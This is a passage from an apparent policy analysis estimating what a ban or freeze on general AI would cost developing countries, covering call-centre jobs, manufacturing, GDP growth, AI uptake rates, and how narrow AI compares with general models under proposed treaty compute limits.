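Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after more than a decade without a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. Half of the call-centre workers in these countries who leave for another job move to other customer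 service, sales or office roles, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to better-paid work in areas such as technical support or software.

The Philippine industry's own figures look much healthier. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both sets of figures could be right, since the Philippines may be taking work from more expensive countries while the total amount of work shrinks. AI could help it do so. An early translation tool on eBay raised exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI may now be making labour easier to trade across languages in the same way (Fortune, 2026).

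Growth in the Philippines is slowing, however. In July 2026 the industry association cut its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million (Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*). The industry had 1.9 million jobs in 2025. Headcounts may also understate losses, because Philippine firms can leave workers unassigned for up to six months without dismissing them.

The new forecast is between 360,000 and 650,000 jobs below the old one. The industry earns about $21,000 per worker, so the shortfall would be worth roughly $8 billion to $14 billion a year, or 1.5% to 3% of Philippine GDP. That is an upper limit on AI's damage. The old target required jobs to grow 9.6% a year, which was optimistic even without AI. Some firms will earn the same revenue with fewer workers, and many of those who lose their jobs will find other work. American proposals to move call centres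 back to the United States may also be discouraging new contracts.

India faces similar pressure in software. The industry's trade body, Nasscom, expects that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance and call centres (Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026)), and the largest firms are hiring far fewer new graduates (CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026)). Across South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Hiring has slowed more at multinationals than at local firms. The World Bank thinks this may be partly because work is returning to rich countries, since a multinational can easily move an automated task back to its head office.

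Existing models caused whatever losses have occurred so far, so a freeze would not reverse them. It would save only the jobs that better models would have taken, such as those that involve handling angry customers with unusual problems. Withdrawing existing models could bring back some of the lost work, but only if the withdrawal also covered the Chinese models that a company could use instead.

### The route through factories

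South Korea, China and Vietnam all grew quickly by exporting manufactured goods. Foreign companies came for the cheap labour, farm workers moved into factories where they produced far more, and local firms learned from their customers. Critics of AI fear that it will keep other countries from growing the same way.

Garment jobs could leave poorer countries if machines elsewhere could do the work more cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labour in a shirt costs 50 cents in Dhaka and that shipping and tariffs add 70 cents. A machine in Texas would have to do the same work for less than $1.20 to bring the job back. Today's robots handle soft cloth too badly to do that. General AI might eventually control robots well enough, and Ethiopia's low wages would then no longer attract garment factories.

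Earlier robots had mixed effects on poorer countries. The economist Marius Faber found that American robots reduced employment in Mexican regions that exported to the United States. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries imported more from poor countries after adopting robots, because they expanded and needed more parts. Manufacturing was also becoming a weaker route to development before modern AI. Dani Rodrik showed a decade ago that its share of jobs now peaks earlier in a country's development, and at a lower level, than it once did. Attributing all of manufacturing's weakness to general AI would overstate what a ban could save, especially since narrow AI can also run robots.

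A ban would also destroy some factory jobs. Poor countries supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, and these goods made up nearly 17% of world trade by the end of 2025. The largest exporters in this group of countries are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. If a treaty halted the training of larger models, orders for this equipment would probably fall, and workers in Penang, Malaysia, could lose their jobs years before robots replaced any garment workers in Addis Ababa.

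### When the net loss is large, small or negative

Poor countries would forgo a large gain in GDP if general AI would otherwise keep improving, speed up research and reach them through their own use, cheaper imports or a share of the profits. The forgone gain would be small if Acemoglu's estimate is about right. It would also be small under a freeze if most of the gain would come from wider use of existing models.

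The forgone gain can even be negative, meaning that a country would be richer under a ban. Consider a country where, as in the Philippines, service exports bring in revenue of around 8% of GDP. Suppose AI adds 0.3 points a year to growth in the rest of the economy, or about 3% of GDP after ten years, but replaces 40% of the export business. If the workers who lose their jobs produce half as much elsewhere, the country loses 1.6% of GDP (8% × 0.4 × 0.5) and is still 1.4% better off with AI. If AI replaces all of the export business, the country loses 4% and would be 1% better off with a ban. These estimates somewhat overstate the losses, because part of the industry's revenue pays for imported inputs.

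Niger has hardly any call centres, so a ban could save few jobs there today. It could save more in future if Niger would have built an export industry without general AI, but that is harder to establish than the loss of an existing job. Even if general AI would lower Niger's GDP, a ban would not necessarily be good for the country overall, since better medicines could be worth more to its people than the lost exports.

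### Growth forgone over ten and twenty years

Small differences in growth become large over time. If GDP starts at *G*, grows at a rate *g* under the ban and would have grown by *x* more without it, the GDP forgone in year *t* is:

*G* × [(1 + *g* + *x*)ᵗ − (1 + *g*)ᵗ]

The table applies this to an economy of $100 billion that would grow by 4.1% a year under the ban. It assumes that the ban lasts for the whole period and removes the entire net effect.

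| Extra growth without the ban (*x*) | Basis | Forgone in year 10 | Forgone in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | Less than half of Acemoglu's American figure | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 0.3 points | Half the midpoint of published estimates | $4.4 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 0.8 points | The World Bank's most optimistic scenario for developing economies | $11.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
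| 1.9 points | The fastest June scenario, with equal gains everywhere | $29.6 billion | $97.3 billion |
| −0.2 points | Invented case in which lost exports outweigh the gains | −$2.8 billion | −$8.4 billion |

These losses are for a single year. With 0.8 points of extra growth, they would total about $58 billion over the first ten years and $300 billion over twenty. If a freeze preserved half of the extra growth, the economy would grow by 4.5% a year and the loss would be slightly more than half as large.

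If the ban ended after ten years and the economy then grew by 4.9%, GDP in year 20 would still be about $19 billion lower than without a ban. The gap would close only if the economy grew faster than that for a time. The World Bank's model of Poland, a high-income country, suggests that the gap might not close, because delay there forfeits gains that the economy cannot recover later. A poorer country might do better by starting with cheaper and more mature AI, much as many African countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines.

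## Adjusting for how much would reach poor countries

A ban would cost poor countries only the benefits that would otherwise have reached them, so an estimate needs a realistic figure for uptake, the *u* in the formula. Nobody knows what uptake will be in the 2030s, but there is good evidence on how earlier technologies spread and on who uses AI now.

### Diffusion lags

New technology used to take decades to reach poorer countries. According to the World Bank, they adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich countries began using it, electricity after about 40 years, and computers and the internet after about 20. ChatGPT reached them within months. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. The World Bank says AI spread faster because people can use it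 on devices they already own, many tools are free or cheap, and users can easily switch between providers.

The comparison overstates how fast AI spreads. The older lags measure the time until wide use, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of web traffic from a time when few people anywhere used it. About three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so even with half of the traffic, the average person there used ChatGPT only about a quarter as much as the average person in a high-income country. Their share of the traffic had fallen to a little over 40% by April 2025, according to World Bank figures.

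The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar pattern in two centuries of data on 25 technologies. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they once did, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has widened. Early arrival is therefore weak evidence of high uptake.

### AI use by country

Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In the first half of 2025 the share was 22.9% in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives shares of 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, though the share rose by about a quarter in both groups.

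These averages put India and Niger in the same group. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) separates countries by income and measures use by visits to the websites of the 60 most popular generative AI tools. The table adds World Bank figures on data use.

| | High-income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | 24% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
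| Monthly visits to the 60 tools per internet user | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Internet data used per person in 2023 | 1,400 GB | 400 GB | 100 GB | 5–6 GB |

Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so ChatGPT's website had roughly two users there for every 1,000 people. These usage figures are probably too low. They leave out people who use AI through other services, such as farmers who use Farmer.Chat. They also cover China poorly, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. Microsoft's broader measure gives higher numbers, but fewer than 10% of working-age people in most Sub-Saharan countries still use AI, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

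Liu and colleagues also report that the number of ChatGPT users in lower-middle-income countries grew 37% in a year. If that rate continued and the number of people online stayed the same, those countries would take about five years to reach the 24% that high-income countries had in 2025. Low-income countries, starting from 0.7%, would take about eleven.

Anthropic's data on its chatbot, Claude, show a similar divide. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scores 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* finds that use has become more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of use per person, up from 45%.

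Anthropic attributes most of the unevenness to income. It estimates that a country with 1% more GDP per head has 0.7% more use per person, so a country with a tenth of the income would have about a fifth of the use. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, uses the same data to argue that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. Microsoft's figures offer some support. South Africa's share was 23.1% in early 2026 (IT-Online), while Thailand, which is richer, had 13.4% a few months later (InfoQuest, *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ*, 2026). Income alone is therefore a poor guide to uptake in any one middle-income country.

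### Barriers that better AI could lower

Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Some of the barriers are physical, and better software can do little about them. Others exist partly because today's AI is not good enough.

About 89% of people in the Global South have electricity, but the supply often fails. A phone needs little power and its owner can charge it at a shop, whereas a clinic's computer needs power whenever a patient comes in. AI can help engineers manage a grid, but it can't quickly replace missing power lines.

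**Internet and phones.** Microsoft puts internet access at 90% in the North and 66% in the South. Among people who were online in early 2026, about 31% used generative AI in the North and 23% in the South, so access accounts for roughly half of the overall gap. In Sub-Saharan Africa, some 900 million people are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Better AI can't extend mobile networks, but it could make more use of the phones people already have. A model that spoke well could answer voice calls from basic phones, which are more common than smartphones in many low-income countries. A capable model small enough to run on a cheap phone would need no connection.

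Mobile broadband became 8% cheaper in low-income countries between 2022 and 2023, but the World Bank still calls broadband costs there prohibitive. High data prices limit chatbots less than they limit video, because a written question and answer take a few dozen kilobytes at most. A thousand of these exchanges use less data than ten minutes of ordinary video. The models are also already cheap. The upper end of the cost in the Rwandan study was half a cent per answer. At that price, a ministry could answer 50 questions from each of ten million farmers for $2.5 million a year.

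Of the barriers to AI use in poor countries, language is the one better general AI could reduce most. Microsoft finds that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. But AI's performance in other languages can catch up with English quickly, as it has in Japanese. On a standard test of knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. By 2024 the gap was nine points, and on a harder test GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

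Microsoft credits AI's improved Japanese for part of that growth. But Microsoft sells AI, and Japan has fast internet and far more training text than Malawi. The Rwandan study is more relevant, since most of its models handled Kinyarwanda well, but only as corrected text, and many of the people who would gain most from AI can't read or write.

About 48% of people in the Global South have basic digital skills, compared with 70% in the North. Early users in poorer countries tend to be educated. More than half of teachers in many middle-income countries say they use AI, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) finds that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the lowest-income countries. Being able to speak to AI would help people who can't type or search, but it would not by itself help them recognise bad advice, which was the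 difficulty for the weaker business owners in Kenya.

**Institutions.** Organisations change slowly even when the technology works. Factories had to rearrange their floors before electric power made them much more productive. Only 23% of formal firms in India use AI in any way. The American figure is 43%, and Indian firms are even further behind in more advanced applications. More than 80 governments have published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda's is the only one among the 25 low-income countries. Organisations might need to change less to use AI agents than to use today's assistants. For example, a clinic without electronic records can't use AI Consult, but a future model might listen to the visit and write the records itself.

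**Foreign suppliers.** Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, which leaves it dependent on foreign companies. Those companies can raise their prices, and their governments can cut off access. Better AI could increase this dependence if only a few firms could afford to train it. Downloadable models offer some protection, because no supplier can withdraw a copy that already runs on a server in Nairobi. But the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

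### Disease and climate versus institutions and trade

Wide use of AI would not necessarily make a country much richer. Rethink Priorities argues that the effect depends on why the country was poor, and considers three explanations from development economics.

One is geography, since tropical countries have more disease, damaging heat and poorer soils. AI looks most promising here because many of these burdens persist partly for lack of knowledge, such as how to make an effective drug or an accurate forecast.

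How much of the gain reaches people also depends on their country's institutions. AI can help an honest tax office catch evasion, but it can also help an authoritarian government watch its citizens more cheaply. Rulers who need fewer workers may have less reason to educate people or listen to them. AI also increases demand for minerals from badly governed places. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, unregulated mining of rare earths for Chinese chipmakers helped finance the regime.

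The last explanation is trade. Rethink Priorities shares the worry that automation may stop poor countries from developing through factory exports, and it also raises service exports as a possible alternative.

Rethink Priorities concludes that an optimistic view of AI and development holds only if geography is the main constraint, AI does not make institutions much worse, and the factory route survives or has a credible replacement. It doubts all three conditions and expects real but partial gains, much like those from M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but there is much less evidence that it raised productivity across the economy.

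The argument is persuasive about growth but less so about health. A child who survives malaria benefits whether or not her country builds an export industry, and Rethink Priorities accepts that such gains matter in themselves. An estimator should therefore use the argument mainly to lower the figure for income, and reduce the figure for DALYs only where weak institutions would keep a tool out of clinics. A ban would also prevent only some of the political harm, because facial recognition and predictive policing are narrow AI, which the proposed bans would mostly allow. It would do more to stop governments from using better general models to read millions of private messages.

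Optimists reply that institutions are weak in large part because they lack skilled people, and that AI can supply the skill. The World Bank says that training enough doctors and officials can take generations, while AI could put expert knowledge within reach of millions much sooner. Kenya's judiciary already uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog. But the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says the gains depend on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Sceptics doubt that those gaps will close soon.

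Rethink Priorities sets aside superintelligence, from which people like Amodei and Barnett expect far more. Such AI might remove many of the barriers itself by designing cheaper solar panels, planning power grids and managing medicine supply chains. That possibility is a good reason to include a high case for uptake, but it is still a projection, and even a well-designed grid will soon fail if the utility can't collect payment from its customers.

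### Uptake after ten years

For tools that people use on their own phones, a simple way to estimate uptake is to multiply the share of people who will be online in ten years by the share of those online who will use general AI for that purpose. Both shares in the table are judgements, and the results are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Country group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 35% × 15% ≈ 5% | 45% × 35% ≈ 15% | 60% × 60% ≈ 35% |
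| Lower-middle-income | 65% × 25% ≈ 15% | 75% × 45% ≈ 35% | 85% × 70% ≈ 60% |
| Upper-middle-income | 85% × 35% ≈ 30% | 90% × 60% ≈ 55% | 95% × 80% ≈ 75% |

The starting shares of people online are International Telecommunication Union estimates: about a quarter in low-income countries, a little over half in lower-middle-income countries and four-fifths in upper-middle-income countries. For low-income countries, the low case adds one percentage point a year and the middle case adds two. The high case would probably require much cheaper phones and data.

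The low figure for AI use among people online in low-income countries, 15%, is roughly what 0.7% would become after ten years of 37% annual growth. In lower-middle-income countries, the low figure of 25% is barely above the current rate in the Global South, and the middle figure is nearly double that rate. The high figures for both groups are close to current use in Singapore (64%) and the United Arab Emirates (70%), so such rates are possible, but those two countries are rich and well connected. The 80% figure for upper-middle-income countries is higher than any country has reached so far.

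Current usage data include anyone who tries a chatbot for any purpose, so the low column is the safer choice for specialised uses such as health advice.

When an institution runs the tool, uptake depends largely on that institution. Patients at a clinic with AI Consult don't need phones, and India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts to 38 million farmers without requiring them to install an app. With a capable ministry, uptake could therefore exceed the figures in the high column within a few years, but it would be close to zero in a country whose ministry never adopted the tool. The ranges don't apply to new medicines, whose arrival often depends on donors, or to GDP estimates that already allow for adoption.

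These figures all assume that general AI keeps improving. Under a freeze, existing models would continue to spread, but uptake would probably rise more slowly without better speech features and wider language coverage, especially in the poorest countries. About 600 million people live in low-income countries, so general AI would reach about 90 million of them in the middle case and 30 million in the low case.

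## Subtracting what narrow AI could still deliver

After uptake, an estimate needs the retained share (*r* in the formula) for each application. Every proposed ban would still allow a program that reads chest X-rays, but a strict one could prohibit a chatbot that answers farmers' questions.

### A test for any application

Four questions help to set the figure:

1. Does the task need open-ended language or reasoning, or only a label, a score or a forecast?
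2. Does a task-specific system already do the job about as well as a general one?
3. Did developers build the narrow tool from a general model?
4. Would the tool keep improving under the ban?

Narrow AI could still easily deliver tuberculosis screening. The program only has to score each X-ray, which it already does better than local radiologists. Its developers trained it on X-rays and could retrain it on new ones even if language models were banned. Narrow AI would struggle to replace an assistant that checks a clinician's whole plan, because the assistant has to read free text about almost any illness. AI Consult, one such assistant, runs directly on a general model.

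| Application | Needs open-ended language? | Narrow system as good? | Built from a general model? | Improves under a freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-rays | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monsoon forecasts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secondary-school maths practice | Partly | Nearly | Some tools | Yes, slowly |
| Answers in Swahili for new mothers | Yes | No | Yes | A little, with new data |
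| Checking a clinician's plan | Yes | No | Yes | A little, with better training for staff |

The retained share can shrink over the course of a ban if AI would otherwise have improved. In the clinic estimate, the existing assistant averted 13 deaths a year, and one that noticed more errors averted 18. A freeze would make no difference until the better assistant would have arrived. From then on, the clinics would avert 13 deaths a year instead of 18, or 72% as many. If the better assistant would have arrived halfway through a ten-year ban, the average for the decade would be 84% (130 ÷ 155). If clinicians would also have trusted it more, so that it averted 28 deaths a year, the share in the later years would be only 46%.

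### The case that much would survive

The World Bank's latest World Development Report offers good evidence that a high share of the gains would be retained. Many gains from AI are already visible in public services, and the World Bank says they "largely result from predictive AI algorithms", which produce scores or forecasts rather than text. In Brazil, for example, a model uses past audits to predict which local governments are most at risk of corruption, so that federal auditors know where to look. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank press release, August 2026).

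Some of the Bank's examples of small AI support Gill's claim. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, identifies diseased cassava leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers. Cough Against TB, which the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI built with the government, flags nine in ten people with tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, though that figure doesn't account for false alarms. A program with one task is also easier to test than a general model, and it can keep a patient's data on the phone.

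But Gill was telling governments what they need to build, which doesn't imply that poor countries would do equally well if nobody trained large models. A ministry in Lilongwe doesn't need to train a large language model because Meta and Alibaba have already trained some and let people download them. The World Bank advises local developers to start from such models, though by its figures the share of notable new models that are open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025.

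The evidence of gains so far is also skewed towards older technology. Governments have used predictive AI for many years, while chatbots became widely available only at the end of 2022, and a good trial takes years to plan, run and publish. We therefore have better evidence on the benefits of predictive AI, which a ban on general AI would still allow, than on the benefits a ban would prevent.

Much small AI is not narrow. The three tools the World Bank highlights alongside Nuru and Cough Against TB all use general models. The Kenyan service for mothers, PROMPTS, runs on an adapted version of Llama. Rori and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, use large models in the cloud. A freeze would leave all three in place, but a withdrawal could remove the models they depend on.

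### How small models depend on large ones

The World Bank says developers typically adapt small models from larger ones. They can fine-tune a model, as Jacaranda Health did, or continue its original training on a large amount of new text. A consortium led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence used the second method to turn a Llama model into Latam-GPT, which is better suited to Latin America.

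In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Ordinary training uses only the word that came next in a text. Distillation also uses the teacher's estimate of how likely each alternative was, so the student learns more from every sentence. Meta used larger Llama models this way to train the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A model with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop.

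Methods like these helped small models improve quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest such model had 3.8 billion, according to the World Bank. That model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, was trained partly on text generated by larger models.

This process could continue for a while under a freeze, because the existing teacher models would remain. Developers could spend years distilling today's large models into versions small enough for a cheap phone, though the owners of closed models may forbid this. But a student model rarely does better than its teacher across a wide range of tasks. Under a long freeze, small models would probably approach the level of today's best large ones and then improve much more slowly.

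Some small models are not derived from a general model. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes light translation models for languages such as Hausa, Wolof and Lingala. The developers compressed them from NLLB-200, a large Meta model that only translates. A ban that spared narrow AI would allow both the original and the compressed versions.

### Useful models and the training limits

A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

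training compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The table compares the training compute of some useful models with the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The protein figures come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), and those for SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Llama come from *ÜberWeb* (2026). The Gemma figure comes from applying the formula to 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

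| Model | Training compute | A new one under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M (proteins) | About 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| ProtBERT (proteins) | 6 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| GraphCast (weather) | About 10²² | Close to needing approval |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Llama, 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
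| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training a simple image program takes far less computation than even the lower limit allows. If a network used 10 billion operations to read an X-ray, and training took three times that per image over 50 passes through a million images, the total would be 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Developers could do more than 6,000 such runs before reaching 10²².

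The limits would affect national language models much more. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) considers what Brazil or Mexico would need for a model good enough for education, legal reasoning and public administration. It assumes training would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the treaty's upper limit. The Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ would allow this model and every model in the table.

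Small models made by distillation depend on larger ones, so their own training compute understates what was needed to make them. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which the treaty would allow with approval. But one of the models it was distilled from had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far above the limit.

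Adapting an existing model would be easier. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate it. Someone could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion more tokens, probably more Swahili text than exists online, before needing approval at 10²² FLOP. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the 10²³ limit would allow about 240 billion tokens, which might constrain a project for a whole continent. No training limit would apply to giving a model new documents to consult, because this does not change its parameters. Buenos Aires improved its WhatsApp assistant this way, linking it to information on more than 1,300 government procedures.

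Approval could still be a burden. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve it in writing. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a small Swahili model from scratch would have to satisfy both. The treaty lists medical technology and self-driving vehicles as possible exemptions, even above the upper limit, but either country could veto them. It does not list farming or education, though its technical body could exempt other activities it considered safe.

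### Where specialists win and where general models win

In tests from 2025 and 2026, specialist systems tended to do best when the answer was a label or a number, and they often cost much less. General models tended to do best when a task involved explaining, planning or combining different kinds of information.

**Medical images.** *Does Bigger Mean Better?* (2025) compared a small neural network trained for a single task with BiomedCLIP, a large medical model that matches images to text. On tuberculosis X-rays, the large model became competitive only after the researchers adjusted the score at which it reported disease. With the same adjustment, it beat the small network at detecting pneumonia. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3, outperformed much larger general models on medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.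 Its smallest version used a five-hundredth as much computation as the most computationally demanding model in the comparison.

Training a model on medical data does not guarantee reliability, however. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested three medical models and one general model on 12,200 chest X-rays. None was best on every measure. All four were worse at recognising tuberculosis when the other patients had different illnesses rather than being healthy, and a clinic's patients are rarely healthy. On one set of X-rays, the medical models did worse than chance at telling tuberculosis from pneumonia. The models worked from written descriptions of the disease, so these results are weaker evidence about dedicated programs like those tested in Dhaka.

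At an internet hospital, a model with 100 million parameters sorted patients' requests better than a general model about 70 times its size. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* acknowledges that the comparison was uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own data. The result is still encouraging for narrow AI, since a hospital with good records can train a model this small cheaply.

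**Clinical questions.** Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a language model for doctors that draws on medical literature. One of them, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), favoured the general models. In the version that Nature Medicine published in June 2026, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on American medical licensing questions and OpenEvidence 89.6% (EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*). In realistic medical conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The test answers may have been in the general models' training data, but doctors also preferred those models' responses to 100 real questions when they did not know which system had written each one.

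In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to 620 real questions. On accuracy, the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. On questions from another source, its lead fell to 14 points. Neither study measured patients' health, and answers that suit an American cardiologist may not suit a clinical officer in Kenya.

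If general AI were withdrawn, it would hardly matter which study is right, because OpenEvidence is itself a language model that can discuss almost any illness. A regulator might or might not count it, or MedGemma, as narrow. On psychiatric cases, MedGemma identified specific disorders better than nearly all general models but scored 82% on treatment plans, against 96% for the best general models (*PsychiatryBench*). On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical cases, general models did consistently better than medical ones. Results like these don't prove that medical training is useless, because the general models are often newer and larger (*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*).

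**Translation.** Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, asked speakers of two West African languages to rate translations by three general models. Translations into Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe, which has about 2.3 million, scored 1.0 to 2.2. An older specialist model for Fongbe and related languages reached 44.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with at most 7.2 for the general models. But these BLEU scores come from different tests. The specialist was tested on religious text like its training data, and the general models' test contained errors. A specialist may well be better for Fongbe, but these scores can't show by how much.

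Southeast Asian developers released 35 language models for their region between 2020 and 2024, and the World Bank says such models can sometimes beat the largest global ones in local languages. One of them, SEA-LION, handles more than ten languages, but its recent versions are built on general models from Google and Meta, so it is evidence for adapting general models locally more than for narrow AI.

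Health advice requires both medical knowledge and good language skills. In *HealMed* (2026), a general model, DeepSeek-V3, and a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, both averaged 61% on one set of medical questions in several languages, but scored 35% and 39% in their weakest language. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer general model, stayed above 60% in every language. The better general model closed much of the gap between languages, which medical training had done little to close. A freeze could therefore harm people who speak languages with little digital text.

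Weather models work on millions of measurements of temperature, wind and pressure, and general language models are not a substitute for them. Some weather models are nevertheless foundation models. Microsoft trained Aurora on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves. A ban that defined general AI as any foundation model would cover Aurora, even though it can't generate text.

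In biology, narrow and general AI mostly do different jobs, as AlphaFold and Robin do. Specialist models can also be small. *C3P* (2026) reports that PromoGen2, with 149 million parameters, was about as good as a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 at finding bacterial genes that switch on together. Both are biology models, so the comparison does not test a general model, but it suggests that a compute limit would leave room for progress on some tasks.

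### Small needs, falling costs and restricted research

One general model can serve thousands of small needs that nobody would fund separate software for. In a single morning, a district officer in northern Ghana might want a letter in Dagbani, a formula for a budget spreadsheet and a summary of a new rule on land titles.

Suppose a country has 1,000 tasks that AI could help with. Twenty are worth $1 million a year each, and the other 980 are worth $20,000 each, for a total of $39.6 million. If a narrow tool costs $100,000 a year to build and maintain, only the 20 large tasks justify one, for a net value of $18 million. Narrow tools would then deliver about 45% of the value of a nearly free general model. These figures are invented, but the World Bank warns that in practice a tool for poor people may never repay its cost, because the people it helps can't pay for it. This loss would occur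 mainly under a withdrawal, since a freeze would leave existing models available for the other 980 tasks.

Progress at the frontier also makes AI cheaper. The price of processing a million tokens with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Better chips and competition account for some of the fall and would continue under a freeze. But developers also learned to get the same ability from far smaller models, and a freeze would restrict much of that research.

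The lost savings would be small for simple questions, because an answer already costs a fraction of a cent, but larger for agents. A system that works for an hour on a district's vaccine deliveries uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so many poor governments could afford it only after prices had fallen further.

Research restrictions could also catch useful narrow work. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a model for translation. The transformer later became the basis of general language models and an important part of AlphaFold. A regulator in 2017 could not have blocked the dangerous uses of that idea while allowing the helpful ones. Under the treaty, runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and the methods it associates with frontier models include ways of dividing text into tokens. Existing methods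 often split words in non-Latin scripts into meaningless fragments. A better method could help Amharic speakers, but it could also improve a general model.

### Underused models and redirected money

Supporters of a ban can reply that poor countries have barely begun to use existing models. Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at UN Global Pulse, an innovation lab of the UN Secretary-General, lists high access costs, weak language support and restrictions by country among the obstacles. Funding and local engineering could reduce all three without a more capable frontier model. In the first few years of a freeze, wider use of existing models could easily bring larger gains than better models would have.

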